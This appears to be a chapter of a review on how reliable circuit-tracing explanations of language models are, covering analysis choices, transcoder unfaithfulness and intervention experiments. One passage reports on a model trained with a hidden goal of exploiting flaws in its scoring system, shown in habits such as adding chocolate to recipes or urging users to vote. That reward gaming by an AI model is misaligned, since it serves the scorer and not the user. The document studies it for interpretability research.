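Choosing a prompt still leaves many decisions open, which psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) traces the concern about them to Simmons and colleagues, who warned that undisclosed flexibility in an analysis lets researchers present almost anything as significant. Even an honest researcher who makes each choice sensibly can drift towards the expected answer if they choose with the result in mind.

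In circuit tracing, the main choices come in this order:

1. The prompt, including its wording. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" in front of their sums because the 18-layer model did much better with it.
2. The output token. Each graph traces back from a particular token. "Austin" is an obvious choice, but a long answer offers many. Lindsey and colleagues traced refusals from the opening "I", as a proxy for the decision to refuse.
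3. The pruning threshold, which can decide whether a reader sees a few dozen nodes or a few hundred.
4. The grouping of features. One feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.
5. The labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a label such as "say during" is usually broader than the feature it describes.
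6. The layer at which to intervene. Cross-layer features write to many layers, and the standard procedure requires a cut-off.
7. The strength of the intervention. Turning a request for an antonym into one for a synonym took six times the normal activation. In the first acronym example, reversing one small group of features had little effect, but multiplying it by −5 did.
8. The measure of success. It could be a change in other features, a drop in the probability of the answer or a new answer that makes sense.

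It is easy to underestimate how much the choice of which results to report affects the story. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59, the model answered 98. This fits the explanation that the model, having lost the 6, adds 9 to 9 and gets a final digit of 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give a final digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Reporting only the first result could have made the explanation look better supported than it was. They report both and warn readers not to make much of the first.

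The choice of layer raises a problem that is easier to put into numbers. Ameisen and colleagues say that they typically try an intervention at a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Suppose an intervention does nothing real, but each of 18 layers independently has a 5% chance of producing something that looks like a success. The chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

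Trying five strengths at each layer would make 90 attempts and push this above 99%.

Real experiments are less vulnerable than that. Neighbouring layers tend to respond alike, so 18 layers might amount to only four independent attempts, which would lower the chance to about 19%. The published effects are also often large and specific. A meaningless disturbance might well stop the model from answering "Austin", but at any layer it is very unlikely to make the model answer "Sacramento" just when the researchers have injected features for California. The sweep matters more for weaker claims, such as one group of features modestly reducing the activity of another. Even when an effect is real, the sweep inflates its reported size, because the published figure is the largest of several.

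Publishing a full sweep can strengthen a claim, because a whole curve is harder to match by luck than a single maximum. In the first acronym example, the graph implied that the effect of suppressing features for the word "Analytics" should level off before layer 13 and then shrink. Ameisen and colleagues showed the effect across layers for comparison.

Different groupings can also pass the same intervention test. For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo's rules sorted 458 features into eight groups, while the human-labelled version had 21 features in five. They used each version to try to steer the answers for the other 49 states towards Austin. The rule-based groups succeeded for 40 states and the human-labelled ones for 38. Both versions evidently contain features that matter, but the test gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

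### How far the choices can move a result

Mahale measured the combined effect of such choices for an older family of methods, which search for the connections between attention heads and MLP layers that produce a behaviour across many similar prompts. The test used GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of seven choices, using only settings from published code, and summarised each resulting circuit in a standard statement about its size and dominant layers. Only about half the combinations (7,561) produced a statement.

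If $p_c$ is the share of combinations that led to statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is roughly

$$F \approx 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

The result was 73%. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

This probably exaggerates how much two competent teams would disagree, because the grid gives equal weight to combinations that few people would choose. Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which layers dominated, disagreement fell to 27%, versus 38% for random circuits. So the methods detect something real, though not very reliably. The study covers one small model and one task, and it did not test attribution graphs, so its percentages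 don't apply to the Anthropic papers.

Mahale's ranking of the choices may be more useful. Fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%, far more than fixing any other single choice. Changing which prompts a run sampled made almost no difference, though the prompts all followed much the same pattern. If something similar holds for circuit tracing, agreeing on what counts as a successful intervention would be a good place to start.

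### Safeguards in the 2025 papers

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before the interventions. They also published interactive versions of their graphs, so readers can inspect the individual features and disagree with how the team grouped them. But the team put the published graphs through an extra round of pruning, and first marked important nodes so that they wouldn't be removed. Readers will find the nodes that the team's account depends on partly because the team protected them. Outsiders also can't repeat the interventions on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

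The papers also report results that don't fit their explanations. According to the proposed mechanism, activating the "unknown name" features on the Michael Jordan prompt should have made the model decline to answer, but apparently this was not enough. For the model with the hidden goal, one graph traced its habit of recommending chocolate in recipes. The hidden-goal features contributed to this habit, but other pathways contributed more. Including both results suggests that the researchers were not reporting only what confirmed their explanations.

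The rhyming case also contradicted the team's expectation that the model would improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. By contrast, they say they had a clear guess about the result when they approached the prompts about unfaithful reasoning, including the cosine example.

The case studies lack two standard protections. The team did not preregister its hypotheses by recording its predictions and analysis plan before seeing the data. It also did not run a blinded comparison, in which the person making a judgement doesn't know which result would favour the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether their graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed. They answer yes, but call the answer subjective.

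It would be simple to try having people label features without seeing the prompt. Someone who knows that the prompt is about Dallas will readily call a feature for Texan law and government "Texas", while someone who sees only the feature's example texts might call it "state law". If these blind labellers often disagreed with the published labels, there would be reason to doubt the story even before any intervention.

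Mahale's study shows that preregistration is also feasible. Before the main run began, Mahale put the plan on record with two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also logged every departure from the plan and noted whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

Checking the work afterward can also help. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability projects by running their code and answering a list of yes-or-no questions. In one example, a reader could not have noticed the problem from the text alone. According to the write-up, the evidence strongly supported the proposed circuit, but when tested, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random.

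### What a testable story would specify

Researchers can adjust a vague story to fit almost any result. If intervening on a "planning" feature doesn't change the last word of a line, they can say that the feature only influences the word, that the model has a backup plan, or that the intervention was too weak, and any of these might be true. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, sets numerical pass marks before the analysis so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. It credits several of its most useful findings to claims that clearly missed their marks.

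Applied to the Dallas story, a plan written in advance might contain the following (the numbers are only examples):

- The prompts: 40 states drawn at random, with the other ten set aside for working out the details below.
- The output token to trace and the pruning threshold.
- A rule for deciding which features count as "Texas" features, or the equivalent for another state, that a second person could apply without help.
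- The layer and strength of the intervention, chosen on the ten spare states and then left alone.
- The expected effects and the expected non-effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features, for instance, but leave the "say a capital" features nearly unchanged.
- The pass mark: swapping in another state's features gives that state's capital for at least 28 of the 40 prompts, while a random group of the same size does so for no more than two.

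The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the plan would have to include a prediction of how much the answer depends on the step through Texas. One such prediction is that suppressing the "Texas" features will at least halve the probability of "Austin". If that turned out to be false, the two-step path might still exist, but it would be a poor summary of how the model gets its answer.

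Finally, the plan needs a rule for prompts that produce no readable graph. Because the method succeeds on about a quarter of prompts, this rule could matter more than anything else on the list. Suppose only 10 of the 40 graphs were readable and the story held for 9 of them. Reporting "9 out of 10" would describe the mechanism in the cases where researchers could see it. An auditor who wants to know how often to expect an answer would need the figure "9 out of 40".

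## Small models whose true mechanism is known

Even if a researcher fixes every choice in advance, the resulting explanation may be true only of the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares that model to a model organism in biology. A result in the replacement model holds for the original only where the two compute alike, just as a result in mice helps human patients only where mice and people work alike.

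In a small enough network, researchers can know the mechanism in full, sometimes because they set the weights themselves. They can then train a transcoder on the network and compare the mechanism it implies with the true one. Nobody can make this comparison directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nobody knows how it completes the Dallas prompt.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to 2024, when researchers who had mostly used sparse autoencoders turned to transcoders. Poor autoencoder features make a network's activations harder to read, but they don't misdescribe how the network computes, because they aren't meant to represent the computation. Transcoders imitate a computation, and different computations can give the same result, just as many algorithms can sort a list. A transcoder could therefore use a different mechanism from the original, match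 it closely on ordinary text, and diverge from it on unusual text. Olah considers this failure of mechanistic faithfulness more worrying than whether transcoders describe mechanisms in the simplest way.

### Two steps that look like one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a tiny network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible combinations. The first layer has four neurons:

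$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a is true and b is false, e equals 1. If b is true and a is false, f equals 1, and if the two match, both neurons stay at zero. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

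It equals 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The network therefore works in two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight active features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding intermediate results.

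A simplified version shows how this is possible. The feature

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

equals 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the remaining true cases, and the sum of all four gives the right answer every time. This is a lookup table, and a graph built from it would show the inputs leading straight to the answer.

The original network doesn't work that way. When Lange and colleagues cut the connection between its two layers, it could no longer compute the answer. PLTs trained on the same network got the mechanism right, with second-layer features that read the intermediate results and were active only when the whole expression was true. A PLT can't use this shortcut because only its second-layer features can reproduce the second layer's output.

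Olah suggested that a transcoder's mechanism can't differ much from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model's internal state after each layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory agreed after every step would probably be the same algorithm. The Boolean CLT matched the network after both layers, but it computed the second layer's output one layer early. Matching each layer is therefore a weaker safeguard for CLTs than for PLTs.

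### Why training favours the shortcut

On an input that makes the expression true, the two-step method needs three active units, two in the first layer and one in the second, while the lookup table needs only one. Training penalises feature activity, so it favours the lookup table as long as writing to an extra layer adds little to the penalty.

In a CLT that keeps a fixed number of features active, a feature can write to extra layers without penalty. Anthropic's penalty also depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining the vectors a feature writes to all layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features, each writing one such vector, would have a total length of $N$. For 16 layers, these lengths are 4 and 16. Ameisen and colleagues also pass the penalty through a tanh function, which levels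 off as its input grows and so further reduces the penalty for the extra length.

The obvious fix is to penalize each layer's vector separately. Lange and colleagues considered this their most promising proposal but hadn't yet trained a CLT that way. In the online discussion of their work, another researcher reported trying it on Qwen 3 models and seeing little change in the distribution of active features across layers. Though this is only one informal result, it suggests that the way length is measured may not be the main cause. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

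### Signs of collapse in language models

The evidence from real models is indirect. On GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs under matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers.

On Gemma-2-2B, they traced prompts that included memorised passages, hand-written examples and random sentences from the web. (Their text gives 60 prompts, but the chart's caption gives 45.) With a CLT, nearly all the positive contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers, whereas with PLTs it came fairly evenly from all depths.

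We would expect both results if CLTs collapse several steps into one, but they could also occur when a CLT describes the model fairly. When several consecutive layers strengthen the same concept, a single early feature that writes to all of them is a fair description, and CLTs are designed to produce such descriptions. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two different teams, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

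In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its input direction resembled that of any single neuron in the original model (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the original computation, but call this preliminary. However, because of superposition, a feature can be real without matching a single neuron.

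The most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%. The PLT graph contains features that promote any form of "sell", along with features that are active on lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. This graph suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar and that memorisation adds a correction. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features, and most of its important connections run directly from the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

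Lange and colleagues tested the verb-list features on 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active where expected in 11 of the verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. Pushing them in the negative direction made the model continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These features evidently track something general about verbs, and the model responds to them. But a model can respond to a push along a direction it normally uses little, so the test doesn't settle how the model completes the real licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case and the PLTs wrong.

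### Disputes over what counts as unfaithful

Some readers were not persuaded, including one who described the licence example as a case of a CLT missing one middle-layer feature, which would be weak evidence about CLTs in general. Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective makes such omissions systematic. The Boolean network supports their claim that the objective encourages these omissions, but only more cases like the licence example could show how often this matters in practice.

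Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, because faithfulness matters only if it helps predict behaviour in new situations. The CLT had trained on all 16 valid inputs, so testing this requires an input that is neither +1 nor −1. Take a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. In the original network, e equals 2, the other first-layer neurons equal 0 and the final neuron gives 1. The simplified four-feature lookup table gives 0. The two mechanisms agree on every valid input and come apart outside that set. (The trained CLT might give a different number from the simplified table.)

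Lange and colleagues hold that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. For example, two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and their outputs would always match. The reader answered that they wouldn't care about such a difference.

That position is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast a model's answers, but circuit tracing is supposed to show the steps behind them, such as whether the model identifies Texas before it outputs Austin. The steps also affect how the model responds to edits. Cutting the link between the two layers breaks the Boolean network, although the CLT's account implies that the cut should make no difference.

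### A mechanism that the model doesn't have

Transcoders can also add a mechanism that is missing from the original. Olah's example is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which two ReLU neurons per input can do exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of which are zero when the data are sparse, finds this solution without help. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature of the form

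$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. This feature recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on it. One active feature now did the work of three, which lowered the sparsity penalty. The original layer has no special treatment of $p$, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not. Both repetition and a sparsity penalty were necessary, and memorisation depended roughly on the product of the two.

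With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ as illustrative values, the feature gives exactly the right output for $p$. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, but the memorised feature gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 because it combines the three inputs, which the original layer processes separately.

The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, makes the difference visible. For the first three inputs near $p$, the tables are

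$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To correct this, Olah adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables, which is 6 here. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take too much computation, but estimating the difference takes little: change the inputs slightly in random directions and compare the responses. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate.

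There are two difficulties with using this on real models. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, so the Jacobian looks right while the mechanism is still wrong. Superposition also blurs the original model's Jacobian. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, a small change affects all of those concepts a little, and a good transcoder shouldn't copy these side effects. Olah therefore doesn't recommend a perfect match, and presents the whole note as preliminary.

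Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a per-layer transcoder with that of the original layer, layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of it, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 by themselves. Because of superposition, nobody knows what a good score would be, so 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. It does suggest that this transcoder reproduces the layer's outputs much better than it reproduces their local causes.

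### Attempts to recover known mechanisms

In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire tried circuit tracing on a mechanism in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model tends to continue with a number above 11. Those researchers had found neurons that raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower the probability of years before it.

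Goodfire's CLT had about 590,000 features. The team traced that one prompt, took the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers, and tested them on about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years. Several of these features are active just before larger numbers in ordinary text. Circuit tracing therefore found relevant parts of the model without the laborious experiments of the earlier study.

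The details matched less well. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". Someone who had only these features might describe the mechanism as a collection of special cases, whereas the earlier neurons look more like a general comparison.

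The test itself may explain part of the mismatch. Goodfire measured each feature's effect in isolation and selected features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study had combined many prompts. The reference answer may also be incomplete, since *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already reported new details of the same mechanism, found with an earlier type of transcoder. Few comparable tests exist. Draye and colleagues wrote in 2026 that published applications of CLTs were still limited, and gave Goodfire's replication as one of two examples.

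Per-layer transcoders did better on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier work had traced much of the computation to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three open transcoders. Removing the contributions of those features cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of less closely matched features had no strong effect. This is good evidence that transcoders can find the right components when individual neurons already have recognisable functions.

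A stricter test needs a language model whose parts are all known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Each MLP layer therefore outputs a sum of eight known vectors, which a perfect transcoder would recover. They gave a per-layer transcoder the same number of features and the same limit of eight active at a time. These conditions are about as favourable to the transcoder as possible.

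The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, but the average similarity between a true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.709, where 1 means the same direction. That is an angle of about 45 degrees, a much weaker match than someone who saw only the 1% error would have expected. A sparse autoencoder scored 0.465. The best of 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder had found much of the real structure. The experiment covered one layer of a very small model and didn't test CLTs or attribution graphs.

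### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even complete access to a network may not single out one explanation, though this section has so far treated the true mechanism as a fixed answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters.

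Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute a single XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

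One neuron can be read as two different logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if any value above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might implement them. They tested each match by setting an algorithm's intermediate value, and the matching neurons, to what each would have been on a different input, then checking whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful matches in total. An explanation that passes even a strict intervention test may therefore not be the only one that does.

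As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. The number fell when one network was trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Selecting the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

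These counts overstate the problem for the kind of explanation that circuit tracing produces. They treat two explanations as competing even when both give the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. Thousands of such differences could exist without undermining the claim that the model identifies Texas before naming Austin. That claim would be in doubt if an explanation without the Texas step passed the same tests, and the Boolean CLT shows that this can happen when the only test is whether the outputs match.

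Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. Several explanations of a model may likewise serve equally well if the aim is to predict or steer it. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model reached its answer by a particular kind of reasoning needs tests that can rule out other explanations.

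### From toy networks to language models

A lookup table for the Boolean network is unusually small. Four features can cover every true case, while the two-step method needs five neurons. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step method would need 21 neurons and the lookup table 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be impractical when inputs are more varied.

But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many exist, and only one of those 1,024 would need to be active at a time. A CLT with 30 million features has room to list many common phrases, though not every sentence a user might write. Collapse should therefore be most common on text that appears often in the training data. However, Lange and colleagues say that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which a lookup table should handle best, and they can't yet explain why.

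The evidence from small Boolean networks on identifiability is harder to extend to language models. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the ambiguity isn't confined to logic gates. But those layers were tiny, and a transcoder has to meet demands that their circuits did not, such as reproducing the output of every MLP layer across a large body of text. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models needs to show why.

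If collapse is the main error, a CLT graph is more trustworthy when it shows an intermediate step than when it doesn't. In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" features appeared even though training favours skipping steps. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" are more doubtful, because the CLT may have represented part of the route through Texas as a direct connection. The absolute-value model is a reason not to rely too heavily on this difference, because its transcoder added something that wasn't in the original model.

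The "California" swap worked in the original model, so support for the Texas step doesn't come only from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of such changes reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later. This support is therefore strongest for short stretches of a graph.

Researchers can also look for collapse directly by building a CLT graph and a PLT graph for the same prompt and checking whether an intermediate step appears in only one of them. If it does, they can cut the connection between the relevant layers in the original model, as Lange and colleagues did in the Boolean network. The answer should stay the same if the later layer only strengthens the earlier layer's result, but change if the later layer uses that result to compute something new.

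## Intervention experiments on the original model

The best evidence for the published narratives comes from experiments in which researchers edited features inside the original model and got the answer the narrative predicted. These experiments show that certain internal states can control the answer. They provide weaker evidence about whether the model normally relies on those states, and even weaker evidence about how much it does.

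### How an intervention works

Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure that they call constrained patching. It has five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Choose a group of features and new activations for them. To suppress a group, researchers usually multiply its activations by a negative number. To inject a group, they take its activations from another prompt and often scale them up.
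3. Choose an intervention layer $L$. At every layer up to $L$, work out how the new activations would change the MLP output, and hold the output at that value.
4. Let the later MLP layers run normally, with the attention patterns still fixed as recorded.
5. Measure what happened to other features and to the next token.

If researchers change the activation of a feature in layer $k$ from $a$ to $a'$, the MLP output at each layer $\ell$ from $k$ to $L$ becomes

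$$\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (a' - a)\, d^{k \to \ell}$$

where $d^{k \to \ell}$ is the vector that the feature writes to layer $\ell$. Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. A cross-layer feature may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the change at layer 3 may simply be a response to the change at layer 2. Adding both while also letting layer 3 respond would count the effect twice.

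The drawback is that some of the predicted effects are bound to appear. Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → "Austin", with A in layer 1, B in layer 3 and C in layer 8, and the intervention layer is 5. Suppressing A will weaken B just as the graph predicts, because the experiment and the graph use the same vectors and the same fixed attention patterns, so that agreement doesn't test the graph. A fall in C and in the probability of "Austin" would be evidence for the graph, because those effects depend on layers that run freely. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important validation.

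The edited features belong to the transcoder, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the original model produces the output, so a substitute that misrepresented that model's computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

### Suppressing and swapping in the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the Dallas graph, including "Texas", and saw the main predicted effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The outputs also made sense, since the model named other state capitals with "Dallas" suppressed and gave answers that weren't capitals with "say a capital" suppressed.

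The "Sacramento" swap is better evidence than any of these, because merely disturbing the model is unlikely to produce that particular answer. Swaps with other places also worked, though places that weren't US states needed stronger interventions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

Birardi and Paulo compared their state swaps on Gemma-2 2B with two controls. The swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random groups of features of the same size from the same layers, and 4.2% for groups chosen only for their high influence in the graph. Birardi and Paulo also let attention respond to the edit, as it would in ordinary use. However, many of their swaps injected features for the target capital as well as for the state. If a swap injects "Sacramento" features, an output of "Sacramento" is only weak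 evidence that the model goes through California.

They also found that suppressing an answer is much easier than redirecting the model to a new one. In three of their four prompt families, random groups weakened the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but rarely steered the model to the intended new answer. A fall in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence unless researchers compare it with the fall caused by a random group.

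### Changing one part of a question

In the language case, Lindsey and colleagues used prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt. Each time, the model gave a synonym in the prompt's language. They finally set the synonym features to about six times their activation on the synonym prompt, but the answer began to change at about four times in all three languages.

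The researchers could also replace the features for "small" with features for "hot", or change the language of the answer, while leaving the rest of the question intact. This is some of the most convincing evidence in the paper, because the same injected features led to different words in different languages, so they can't have worked by pushing the model towards one particular word.

The addition test is similar. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year of publication, which equals the year before the journal's founding plus the volume number:

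$$1959 + 36 = 1995$$

When the researchers swapped in features for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through later "sum" features was strong enough to change the prediction. Constrained patching can test indirect effects like this one. The experiment also supports the feature's label, since a feature identified on bare sums had the predicted effect in a bibliography.

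### Suppressing a hidden goal

Suppression is more informative when the graph also predicts what will replace the lost answer. In the medical case, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "preeclampsia" features, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits the competing diagnosis the graph had already shown, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

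The tests on the model with a hidden goal are less specific. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for flaws in its scoring system on three prompts:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task to a finished poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | "chocolate" | "vegetables" |

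The two rows about law schools come from 50 sampled responses, so the model mentioned 911 in 21 of them before the intervention and 3 after. One group of features affected several unrelated habits, which is good evidence that the habits have a common cause. But the case study reports no comparison with random features, and Birardi and Paulo's results show why it needs one. An odd habit like adding an extra rhyme might be easy to disrupt, even by changing random features.

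The chocolate result also shows that a successful intervention can mislead. Suppressing the hidden-goal features was enough to change the answer, even though other pathways in the graph contributed more to "chocolate". Anyone who saw only the intervention might have concluded that the hidden goal was the main reason for the recommendation.

### Agreement across many features

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs on 20 prompts. They set each feature in the graph to zero, one at a time, recorded how much each later feature changed, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

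This is a good result, but easier to achieve than it sounds. The influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used only the size of each change. If the graph showed one feature strengthening another, the test would still count as a success if the first feature weakened the second. The edits also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, where direct effects are almost guaranteed to agree with the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1, ran a related test with per-layer transcoders in the unmodified model and found comparable agreement.

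In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues checked whether the whole local replacement model responds to a disturbance as the original does. They applied the same disturbances to both versions of the 18-layer model and compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8. Errors then compounded from layer to layer: the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size could be very inaccurate, especially with the largest CLTs.

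Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems at odds with the success of their case studies. Part of the explanation may be that the case studies use much easier tests. The researchers usually change a whole group of features and check whether other groups go up or down, often at the layer with the largest effect. A model of the computation can pass that test and still predict poorly what any single feature does ten layers later.

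It makes sense to change features in groups because a single feature often carries only part of a concept. If five features all represent Texas, suppressing one might do almost nothing. But a successful group test doesn't show that each feature belongs in the group. Two of the five could produce the whole effect while the other three did nothing, and the diagram would look the same.

### Doses outside the normal range

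Many of these interventions use activations that the model would rarely or never produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) cite Lindsey and colleagues' work as an example, noting that some of its experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths somewhat ad hoc. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer meaningfully, so they use negative values. They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism and that stronger interventions make up for the missing part. The model may also have other routes to the same answer, such as, on the Dallas prompt, the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues likewise take the strong interventions in the "unknown name" experiments as a sign that they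 had found only part of the mechanism.

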